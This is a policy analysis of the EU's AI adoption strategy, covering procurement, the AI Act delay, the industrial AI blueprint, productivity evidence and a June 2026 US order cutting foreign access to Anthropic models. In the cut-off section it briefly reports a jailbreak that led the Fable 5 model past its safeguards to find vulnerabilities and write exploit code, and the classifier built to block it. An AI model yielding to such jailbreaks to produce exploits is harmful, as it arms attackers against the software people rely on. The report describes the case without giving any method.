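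### Buying European

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said at the strategy's launch that companies "should favour EU solutions where they can". The Commission promotes a "buy European" approach, particularly for public bodies, with a focus on open-source software. It reasons that orders from these bodies will help European AI start-ups grow, which will make the EU less dependent on foreign suppliers.

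Buying European can conflict with adopting AI quickly. In late 2026 the best closed models were American and the best open-weight models were Chinese. A machine-tool maker that insists on a European model may get a weaker product, and if it waits for a better one, it adopts AI later than its competitors. Virkkunen's words "where they can" leave the decision to the buyer, so many firms will probably choose the better or cheaper foreign product.

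The same conflict affects the advice that small firms receive. More than 250 European Digital Innovation Hubs, which the European Commission has renamed Experience Centres for AI, help these firms with new technology. The Commission writes that small firms need impartial advice on which AI products to use, but it also expects the centres to promote European products. An adviser cannot do both when the best product for a small bakery, for example, is American.

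Dignum welcomes the preference for European and open-source products but warns that a European supplier does not guarantee European control. To her, sovereignty means control over the data, the computing power and the model, including the ability to inspect the system, adapt it and switch to another. A hospital that uses a French company's closed model on an American cloud service has little such control. It would have more if it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, though it might still not be able to find out how the developer trained the model. Dignum therefore wants public buyers to test for control and openness as well as origin.

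Buying European also weakens whatever bargaining power large customers have over the companies that build frontier models. A government committed to buying from Mistral cannot offer OpenAI its business in return for better safeguards.

### Delaying the rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, those whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. They include systems that screen job applicants, decide who receives public benefits or form part of a medical device. Their providers must assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026.

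Businesses had asked for a two-year pause, and Draghi had also called for a delay. When the Commission launched the Apply AI Strategy in October 2025, it said it was not considering a delay, Kroet reported. On 19 November, it proposed one in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in 2026. For systems used in areas such as recruitment and public benefits, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

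The delay, like the sector strategy, is meant to remove obstacles to the use of AI. The strategy had already identified the AI Act as one. Companies had told the Commission that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest difficulties in applying the law and were slowing adoption. Many member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce it. The Commission first offered guidelines and a help desk. But a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement while the technical standards are unfinished and there is no authority to consult, so there was a practical case for more time.

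The strategy also contains evidence for the opposite view. It lists limited trust among health workers as a barrier to AI in hospitals. It also reports that farmers distrust AI, fear losing control over their decisions and are unsure who is liable when a system fails. Rules that force a provider to test and document its product give people with these worries a reason to adopt it. Delaying these rules may therefore slow adoption among such users, even if it speeds up adoption by firms worried about the paperwork.

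It also strengthens Dignum's objection to "AI first". The high-risk rules would require providers to show that a benefits system is safe before a public body uses it, which is close to the burden of proof she asks for. The Commission is encouraging public bodies to consider AI first, more than a year before those rules apply.

### The industrial AI blueprint

On 3 June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI and asked him for a report by March 2027. He instead delivered a "blueprint" with initial recommendations on 30 November 2026 because AI was advancing so quickly, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

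Snabe considers Europe "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI but thinks Europe can still gain a great deal from using it. He gives Europe 12 to 18 months to build momentum, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). At the same press conference, von der Leyen said Europe was "perhaps" behind in building the most advanced models but very well placed to use AI.

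The blueprint proposes ten initiatives, which it calls "game changers". The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) lists them all. Six concern priority sectors:

- health
- transport
- advanced manufacturing
- farming and food
- defence and space
- robotics

The other four concern the AI models, AI governance, computing power and semiconductors that these sectors depend on. Each initiative has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. Snabe also names four conditions for faster progress: simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

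Certification could help with trust. If an independent body has already checked a model, each hospital that buys it has less checking to do. According to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), Snabe asked for faster certification, but speed would help adoption only if buyers still trusted the check.

According to Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, the proposals go beyond technology to include retraining and reforms of taxation and the welfare state. Tax reform could replace wage-tax revenue lost to AI, but tax and welfare are mainly national responsibilities, so the Commission could do little without the member states.

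Snabe's position at Siemens drew criticism as soon as the Commission appointed him, as Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*. The European Commission had already said in its notice, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, that it checked for conflicts of interest before choosing him. Snabe would serve unpaid and suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American AI company. He was still chairman of Siemens when he presented the blueprint. Siemens sells factory automation and digital twins, so it would gain from public support for AI in manufacturing. His experience is useful for a plan about factories, but it also gives the Commission a reason to get a second opinion on how much support factories need.

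### What changed in a year

The blueprint covers fewer industries than the Apply AI Strategy but is more ambitious about the technology they use.

| | Apply AI Strategy (October 2025) | Industrial AI blueprint (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Ten industries and the public sector | Six industries |
| Models | Competitions for open frontier models, models for particular industries | Globally competitive models, including Europe's own language and industrial models |
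| Computing power | Use of AI Factories and Gigafactories | A 15 percent share of world capacity by 2030 |
| Chips | Support for devices that run AI locally | A European chip design house and a stronger role in advanced semiconductors |
| AI rules | Guidelines and a help desk for the AI Act | Simpler rules and certification of models |

Telecommunications, climate and culture are no longer priority sectors, and energy now appears alongside computing power as something AI needs. The public sector is no longer on the list either, although governments are among the main customers in health and defence.

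The case for building more in Europe is clearest in robotics. The blueprint warns that without its own AI for robots, Europe's "factories will run on models and platforms developed outside of Europe". It also says robotics could become as important to Europe as the car industry (both passages are quoted in Bracy, *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*). The blueprint predicts that robots will ease staff shortages, including a shortfall of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives, by taking over some lifting, transport and care in hospitals.

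Robotics may also be a better field for European developers than general-purpose models. Developers train chatbots mainly on text and images, which American companies have plenty of. A robot also needs data on force, position, temperature and contact with people. Daniele Pucci, who runs the robotics company Generative Bionics, told a Commission conference in November 2026 that Europe's factories have generated such data for decades. He said the challenge was to make it available, which is the data-sharing problem the Apply AI Strategy set out to solve. Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, said at the conference that Europe has historically struggled to bring robotics research to market.

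Europe has fewer advantages in general-purpose models and chips, so the argument for them is mainly about dependence. *Chips Act 2.0*, a statement by the industrial trade union federation industriAll Europe, notes that the Commission acknowledges persistent weaknesses in its proposal for a new chips law. Europe relies heavily on other countries for chip design and advanced manufacturing. A European design house would address the weakness in design but might still have to send its designs to Taiwan for production.

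The EU is also putting public money into infrastructure. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI Gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public funds that it hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The public share is up to ten times what the Commission mobilised for the whole Apply AI Strategy, but the full €30 billion would be about a twentieth of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. A week before the blueprint, the Commission also proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in European technology companies.

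Von der Leyen says that Europe's advantage lies in using AI, but the largest sum in the plan is for the equipment to develop and run it. Data centres help adoption if firms lack computing power, and they give Europe somewhere to run open-weight models if a foreign supplier cuts off access. Hospitals still have to train their staff to use AI, and factories still have to reorganise their work around it.

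The blueprint is not binding. The public can comment until 22 January 2027, and the Commission will take stock of progress in March, according to CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026). At least three of Snabe's 12 to 18 months will have passed by then. Any recommendation that requires a new EU law will need approval from the Parliament and the member states.

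## What AI adoption has brought Europe so far

European firms have taken up AI quickly, but most of the recorded growth in adoption came too early for the Apply AI Strategy to have caused it. There is some evidence that AI makes these firms more productive, but very little on how much of the gain stays in Europe.

### How many firms use AI

The main figures come from a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. National statistics offices run the survey, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines the results. The share of EU firms using AI rose only slightly between 2021 and 2023, from 7.7 to 8.1 percent, then reached 20.0 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The Commission's strategy cited the 2024 figure, 13.5 percent.

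The latest EU-wide figure is for 2025, but some national statistics offices have published results for 2026. In Germany, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 26 to 37 percent in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it rose by 17 percentage points to 55 percent, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). If the EU-wide share kept rising at its 2025 pace of about 6.5 points a year, it would reach 52 percent in 2030. Reaching the EU's target of 75 percent by then would take 11 points a year, the same as Germany's latest increase.

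AI adoption varies widely across the EU. Denmark led in 2025 with 42.0 percent of firms using AI, while Bulgaria, Poland and Romania were all below 9 percent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Among the larger economies, Italy was below the EU average at 16.4 percent, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

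The gap between large and small firms is just as wide. In Ireland, where the overall rate of 20.2 percent is almost the same as the EU's, 57.7 percent of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 28.6 percent of medium-sized firms and 17.2 percent of small ones, according to the country's statistics office, the CSO. In Poland the figures were 46 percent for large firms and 6 percent for small ones, according to Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026), a report on a group of digitally ambitious EU countries. Ipsos found that the gap was widening in most of these countries.

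In 2025, more than 60 percent of EU firms in information and communication used AI, compared with 40 percent in professional and scientific services and generally less than 12 percent in construction, transport, hotels and restaurants. Ipsos points out that far more people work in sectors with low adoption, such as retail, than in the digital industries responsible for most of the growth.

### What the survey counts as use

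A firm counts as an AI user if it uses at least one AI technology from a list that includes text mining, speech recognition and image generation. A law office where one secretary transcribes dictation with AI counts the same as a car-parts maker that uses AI to inspect every part. If either firm doubled its use the following year, it would still count as one user.

The measure can also understate AI's reach, because it gives a firm with 20 workers the same weight as one with 500. Suppose a region has 90 firms with 20 workers each and ten with 500 each. If 15 of the small firms and six of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 21 percent, but almost half of the region's workers work for a firm that uses it.

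Surveys of how extensively businesses use AI suggest that most use is limited. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) draws on a panel of about 15,000 German workplaces. The share using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025. Most of the workplaces using it relied on free tools, and only about half had spent any money on the technology. Ipsos reports that 60 percent of businesses using AI in Spain were still experimenting and 6 percent described their use as significant.

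The uses that matter most to the EU's industrial plans are rare. In *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand*, a study for the German state development bank KfW, Zimmermann (2026) found that 14 percent of small and medium-sized German firms used AI to generate language. Only 3 percent used it for data analytics, and 1 percent for machines that move autonomously. Factories need analytics and autonomous machines far more than chatbots, but these uses require sensors, clean data and engineers.

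Small changes in the question or the sample produce very different adoption rates. Zimmermann's overall figure for Germany is 20 percent, against 37 percent in the official survey, partly because he includes firms with fewer than ten employees. In October 2026 a Commission survey found that 42 percent of small and mid-sized EU firms used "AI and algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers software that helps managers schedule or monitor staff, and it need not involve AI. Most users called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

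Comparisons with the United States are even more sensitive to wording. The US Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, including the very small ones that Eurostat leaves out, and for years it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so its rates are not comparable with Eurostat's. The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, asks firms in the EU and the US the same questions. In 2025, a little over a third of firms in each place said they used generative AI. The US sample is only about 800 firms, so this result can rule out a large gap in basic use but not a small one. Official Chinese figures mostly count people who use generative AI, so they don't allow a reliable comparison of firms.

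### What happened to productivity

Firms that use AI are usually more productive than firms that do not, but this alone is weak evidence that AI made them so. Well-run firms with money to spare are more likely to buy new technology, and they might have been more productive anyway.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to separate the two explanations. The authors work at the EIB and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They used data on more than 12,000 EU and American firms and proceeded in three steps:

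1. They matched each EU firm with American firms of the same sector and size and with similar investment, innovation, management and financing.
2. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as a measure of how exposed the EU firm was to the technology. A well-run Bavarian toolmaker cannot have caused its American peers to adopt AI, so this measure does not depend on the toolmaker's own success.
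3. They estimated how much more productive EU firms were when this exposure led them to adopt AI, after allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years.

AI adoption raised labour productivity, or output per worker, by 4 percent on average. A firm whose 100 workers each produce €80,000 a year would gain an extra €320,000 in annual output. The study found no job losses. It attributes the gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment and software, so some of the €320,000 has to pay for them.

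The method assumes that American adoption is related to European productivity only through AI, which nobody can fully test. If the kinds of firm that adopted AI early in the United States were also the first everywhere to benefit from better cloud software, the estimate would attribute the gains from that software to AI. The comparison also relies on the EIB's small American sample. The survey question covers big data analytics as well as AI, which helps explain why the survey's adoption figure for Romania is 22 percent, while Eurostat's for 2025 is 5.2 percent. The 4 percent therefore partly reflects older data tools, and may be a poor guide to the effects of chatbots and AI agents.

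The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. Firms gained more when they also invested in software, data and training, and a large firm can spread those costs over more workers. If that is why larger firms gained more, raising the adoption rate among small firms will add less to output than the headline 4 percent suggests.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. Its regressions cover European countries between 2021 and 2025 and control for lasting differences between them, such as Denmark's lead over Romania. Productivity was higher where AI adoption was higher, but this is a correlation, and firms might adopt AI because business is going well. Colajanni works for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, which represents companies that want public support for adoption.

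She found that image recognition and process automation had the strongest links with productivity, but European firms have mostly adopted other types of AI. In 2025 about 12 percent used AI to analyse text, 10 percent to create images, video or audio, and 9 percent to generate text, speech or code. The rapid growth in AI use since 2023 may therefore have added less to productivity than the same growth in AI for factory inspection would have.

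Other evidence is less favourable. Irish firms that adopted AI between 2013 and 2024 had small, delayed and short-lived gains on average, compared with similar firms that did not. Most of that period came before generative AI, but a newer survey, reported in Euronews' *AI benefits for businesses* (2026), found that only 21 percent of EU firms using generative AI had seen benefits so far.

These results are compatible, because an average gain of 4 percent is possible even if four in five users gain nothing, as long as the rest gain about 20 percent. In that case, policymakers would mainly need to know what the successful users did differently, which an adoption rate doesn't show.

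### The IMF's estimates for the whole economy

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have modelled how much AI could raise Europe's total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) covered 31 countries and estimated a total gain of around 1 percent over five years. In a later article, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), they gave the figure as 1.1 percent, or roughly 0.2 percent a year.

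Models of this type add up the gains from individual tasks. They estimate what share of the economy's work AI could help with, what share of that work firms would find AI worth buying for, and how much money it would save them. Suppose AI could help with 30 percent of all work, firms use it for a quarter of that, and the cost of the work they use it for falls by 14 percent. Multiplying the three gives a gain of about 1 percent. If firms used AI for half of the suitable work instead, the gain would double.

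Small changes in these assumptions therefore have large effects, and the results vary widely between scenarios. Richer countries gain more, because more of their people do office work that AI can help with. Misch and colleagues published their model in early 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since. That should raise both the share of suitable work and the savings, but it has less effect on how quickly firms reorganise.

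One of the model's results is often relevant to arguments about the AI Act. Misch and colleagues calculate that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce Europe's gains by more than 30 percent if AI exposure were 50 percent lower in the work those rules affect. The 50 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured such an effect. The result mainly shows how much of the economy the rules affect, since halving exposure removes over 30 percent of the total only if the affected work accounts for more than 60 percent of the gains. If the rules reduced exposure in that work by 10 percent, the loss would be a little over 6 percent of the gains.

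These rules also extend well beyond the AI Act. A requirement that a notary or pharmacist personally carry out a task can block AI even where no AI law applies. The EU's delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties leaves those occupational rules unchanged. Misch and colleagues also recommend deepening the EU's single market, which would let a successful firm spread the cost of an AI system over customers in more countries.

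The estimate for the whole economy roughly fits the one for firms. If firms producing a quarter of Europe's output adopted AI and each became 4 percent more productive, output per worker would rise by 1 percent. But Aldasoro and colleagues' figure includes the effect of extra equipment. The IMF's measure, total factor productivity, leaves that out, so their results imply a smaller gain on that measure. The evidence so far supports a gain close to the 1 percent assumed in the earlier worked comparison, spread over several years, rather than a European productivity boom.

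### Who keeps the gains

American companies receive most of what Europe spends on cloud computing. In July 2025 the market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that European providers held about 15 percent of the European cloud market, down from 29 percent in 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 percent. Most firms use AI models through cloud services or through software that runs on them, so most new spending on AI will probably go to American companies too.

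These market shares overstate how much money leaves Europe. Amazon and Microsoft run data centres in Europe, where they pay for staff, electricity, construction and some tax. The profits and the payments for chips mostly leave Europe, but the companies do not publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate how much stays.

There is no good figure for how much European firms pay foreign suppliers for AI models. Official statistics do not separate spending on models from other spending on software and cloud services, and trade data can mislead. If a German firm buys AI tools from an American company and the invoice comes from that company's Irish subsidiary, the purchase looks like trade within the EU. The $20 billion that European firms paid to foreign suppliers in the worked comparison was an assumption, and no official figure can replace it yet.

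The bill for AI may still be low, since so many German users rely on free tools. For now, that leaves nearly all of the benefit with the users. Europe's experience so far therefore provides little evidence of how much of the benefit suppliers will take once firms depend on AI and suppliers charge full price.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI paid higher wages, while employment stayed the same. So some of the gain reaches employees, at least in the short run, though part of the wage difference might come from firms hiring more skilled people, who would earn more anyway. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to payroll records and found in 2025 that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their study covered only individual workers and chatbots, so it does not contradict the finding on firms, but it is a reason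 not to expect large pay rises from the tools that are spreading fastest.

Evidence on profits and prices is much weaker. Euronews reports that many firms expect AI to cut their costs rather than increase their sales. A firm can keep these savings as profit, or competition may force it to lower its prices, which benefits its customers, including those abroad. No European study has yet traced the savings from AI through to profits and prices across the economy, so it is impossible to say whether governments could recover lost wage taxes by taxing company profits.

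### How much of the growth the strategy caused

The Apply AI Strategy cannot have caused the rise from 13.5 to 20 percent, because firms answered the 2025 survey before the Commission launched the strategy that October. Denmark's rate rose by 14.5 percentage points in that survey, almost as much as Finland's did a year later. Generative AI had already spread to almost a quarter of German workplaces by then, mostly through free tools that anyone could use.

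Statistics Finland surveyed firms about their use of AI in spring 2026, shortly after the strategy's launch. By April the Commission had assigned its €1 billion to funding calls, but applicants still had to win the money and carry out their projects, so very little of it could have reached Finnish firms before the survey. The strategy may have encouraged some managers to try AI sooner, but they were also hearing about it from suppliers, competitors and their own staff.

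Public policy might matter more for firms that the market has not reached. Statistik Austria (2026) found that 77 percent of Austrian firms without AI had never considered using it. Since 30 percent of firms already used AI, that is over half of all firms in one of the EU's leading countries. Across the EU, the most common barrier was a lack of skills, at 70.3 percent according to Gruppo TIM. Advice centres and training could help with both problems, though a free, easy-to-use chatbot might too, without public money.

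To measure what the strategy achieves, the Commission would need to compare places the strategy affected with places it did not. Norway is outside the EU and has an economy similar to those of its Nordic neighbours, but it is an imperfect comparison because it takes part in some of the same funding programmes. A better test would compare hospitals that join the planned screening network early with similar hospitals that join later. If the early group detects more cancers, or examines more patients with the same staff, the network has probably helped. A rise in the EU-wide adoption rate to 75 percent would not by itself show that the strategy had helped.

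## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

The argument for adoption depends on foreign suppliers continuing to sell. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The models were available again within three weeks. By then European governments had learned how little notice they could expect, and several plans to protect them from a longer interruption were circulating.

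### From the April preview to the July return

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body to join.

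A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, with strong safeguards against misuse, went on sale to the public. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

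The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

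On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again to users worldwide the next day.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The government had approved about 20 partners by name, The Next Web (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. It called the arrangement voluntary, and an executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme, under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so refusing would have been risky. The government later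 lifted the limit on GPT-5.6 too.

### Who lost access, and for how long

| Users | What they lost | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| The public in all countries, including the United States | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Approved American organisations and their foreign staff | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5, or the prospect of it | Still awaiting US approval on 30 June |
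| Users of Opus 4.8 and older Claude models | Nothing | – |

Accounts of the episode often do not distinguish Mythos Preview from Mythos 5. The expansion to more than 15 countries was for Mythos Preview. The order did not name that model, and Techzine reported that at least some Glasswing participants kept using it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes a wider loss, in which European members of the programme, including ENISA and NATO, were cut off without notice. ENISA was invited less than two weeks before the order, so it may have lost a tool it had been promised but was not yet using.

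For most of the period, American companies gained no advantage over foreign ones because nobody had access to Fable. Access became unequal on 26 June, when approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 but their foreign counterparts did not.

Fable had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic suspended access, so few firms can have reorganised their work around it. The most exposed were those whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's latest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, advised them to find every internal tool that could call either model and reroute it. It also warned that a substitute might need fresh checks against customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations. Changing the model in the software's settings takes a minute, but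 a bank or hospital may need much longer to approve the change.

### The legal basis

American export rules allow the Commerce Department to tell a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. In its letter to Anthropic, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered the citizens of every country. It also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

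It is doubtful whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so giving a French engineer there a copy of Fable's parameters would probably be an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that an ordinary user sees only the answer, never the parameters or the code, and that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

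The department's best reply would be that access lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay counters that engineers can, with effort, work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as an export. Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government and found the likely legal framework at least plausible on its face.

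Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency process required by the law on emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

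The department withdrew the order a week after that, but this did not settle whether it has the authority to issue another. Even a favourable court ruling would give foreign customers limited protection, because Anthropic complied within hours while disputing the order, and a court would probably need weeks or months to strike down the next one.

### Allied pressure and the reversal

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on Sunday 14 June that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, allied officials suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick, under which friendly countries or selected companies would keep access to the best American models. French President Emmanuel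 Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress within weeks (Reuters, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). The Commission also held talks with the White House.

During the dispute, von der Leyen argued to the American government that the EU should have access as a customer. She said the United States had frontier models with unprecedented capabilities and the EU was becoming a leading market for industrial AI, so the two had "complementary strengths" (quoted in The National, 2026). Her argument was that a large buyer has bargaining power.

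There is little sign that it worked. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The American government first relaxed the order only for American organisations. In a letter of 26 June, which Axios saw, Lutnick credited Anthropic's progress in addressing the risks and its promise to work with the government on future releases. Four days later, he explained publicly that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Neither explanation, as reported, mentioned allies.

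Domestic pressure is at least as good an explanation. Members of Congress were asking questions, American customers had also lost the models, and Amazon and other large companies were working with Anthropic on a fix. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, but the signatories included Americans as well as foreigners, so the letter cannot be credited to allied governments.

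France may have helped indirectly, because Macron brought the leaders and the executives together at the summit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump there, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. Amodei could presumably have met Trump in Washington, though. By the standard this report uses, the allies had no demonstrated influence on the reversal, because nothing suggests that the controls would have lasted longer without them.

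The American government, by contrast, clearly changed a frontier developer's conduct. Anthropic promised it earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and a large amount of computing power for testing. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Users in Europe therefore got Fable back with a restriction their own governments had no part in designing.

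European politicians concluded that the continent depended too much on American technology. Despite their political differences, Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands all called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee on 14 July. The same month, the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to set up secure, structured access to advanced systems. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* welcomes the plan but finds that Europe and the United States still lack political arrangements for resolving such disputes.

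### What a short interruption means for adoption

The cut-off disproves the strong form of the adoption argument, which assumes that paying customers can count on continued access. One department stopped access on a Friday evening, without consulting other agencies, over a weakness whose importance the supplier disputed. Winter-Levy likewise concludes that most countries can use the best models only as long as Washington allows it.

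The cut-off is much weaker evidence that adoption is a mistake. In the earlier comparison, Europe kept $180 billion a year of its gains from AI. Losing all of that for 18 days would cost about $9 billion. The actual loss in June must have been far smaller, because European firms still had Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and every other model they had been using a week earlier.

The order named foreigners because export law deals with foreigners, not to keep the benefits of AI for Americans. The limit on GPT-5.6 shut out nearly all Americans as well. Both measures concerned hacking abilities in models that were new or not yet released. If the pattern holds, foreign customers are more likely to face delays in getting the newest systems than to lose the ones they rely on. Such delays matter much more to a cyber defence agency than to a tax office.

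A future cut-off could still last longer than 18 days or apply more broadly. The government has now cut off access once, and in the 26 June letter Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the policy as volatile and warns that shutting out allied governments and safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation needed in a shared crisis. In 2026 an interruption mostly meant going back to an older model, but interruptions become more dangerous as employers replace staff with AI.

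### Import agreements and second suppliers

Leicht recommends import agreements and redundant suppliers. A government would negotiate an import agreement in advance to secure continued access to frontier models, much as countries sign long-term contracts for natural gas. The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Evian was a hurried version of such an agreement.

Such an agreement would cost little money, but the United States would want something in return, such as stricter security at European data centres or support for its controls on China. Negotiations could take months. The main weakness is enforcement, because no contract with Anthropic can override an American export order, and a promise from one administration may not bind the next. The agreement would be more likely to hold if the importing countries could withhold something too, such as chip-making equipment.

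Even a modest agreement could have helped in June if it had covered how to identify users. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell who was foreign, so a British exemption would have been hard to apply even if the White House had granted one. On 26 June the US government partly solved this with a list of named organisations. European governments could prepare a similar list of hospitals, grid operators and cyber defence teams, have them vetted in advance, and ask for a notice period before any cut-off affects them. The United States might agree to that more readily than to guaranteed access, because it would still be able to cut them off.

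Using more than one supplier is the quickest protection. A firm that has already tested its software with a second company's model can switch within hours, and the main cost is testing and maintaining two systems. This would have worked well on 12 June, when the order applied to one company. But a second American supplier is subject to the same government, which by 26 June was limiting the newest models of two American companies. Reliable protection therefore requires at least one supplier outside American control, and for now the strongest candidates are Chinese.

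### Open models and a European model behind the frontier

An open-weight model gives better protection against withdrawal, because nobody can recall a file that a customer has downloaded. The cost is low, and the best of these models are close behind the closed ones in most work, though less so in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June order. Users who want this protection have to download the model, check it for security problems and arrange access to enough computers to run it before a crisis, since everyone else will want the same computers during one.

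In the worked comparison, an open-weight model yielded $155 billion. If Europe lost access to every American model for a year, it would keep that amount with an open-weight fallback and nothing without one. Even if the chance of such a year were only 2 percent, the fallback would be worth about $3 billion a year as insurance. A public programme to keep tested open models running for essential services would probably cost less.

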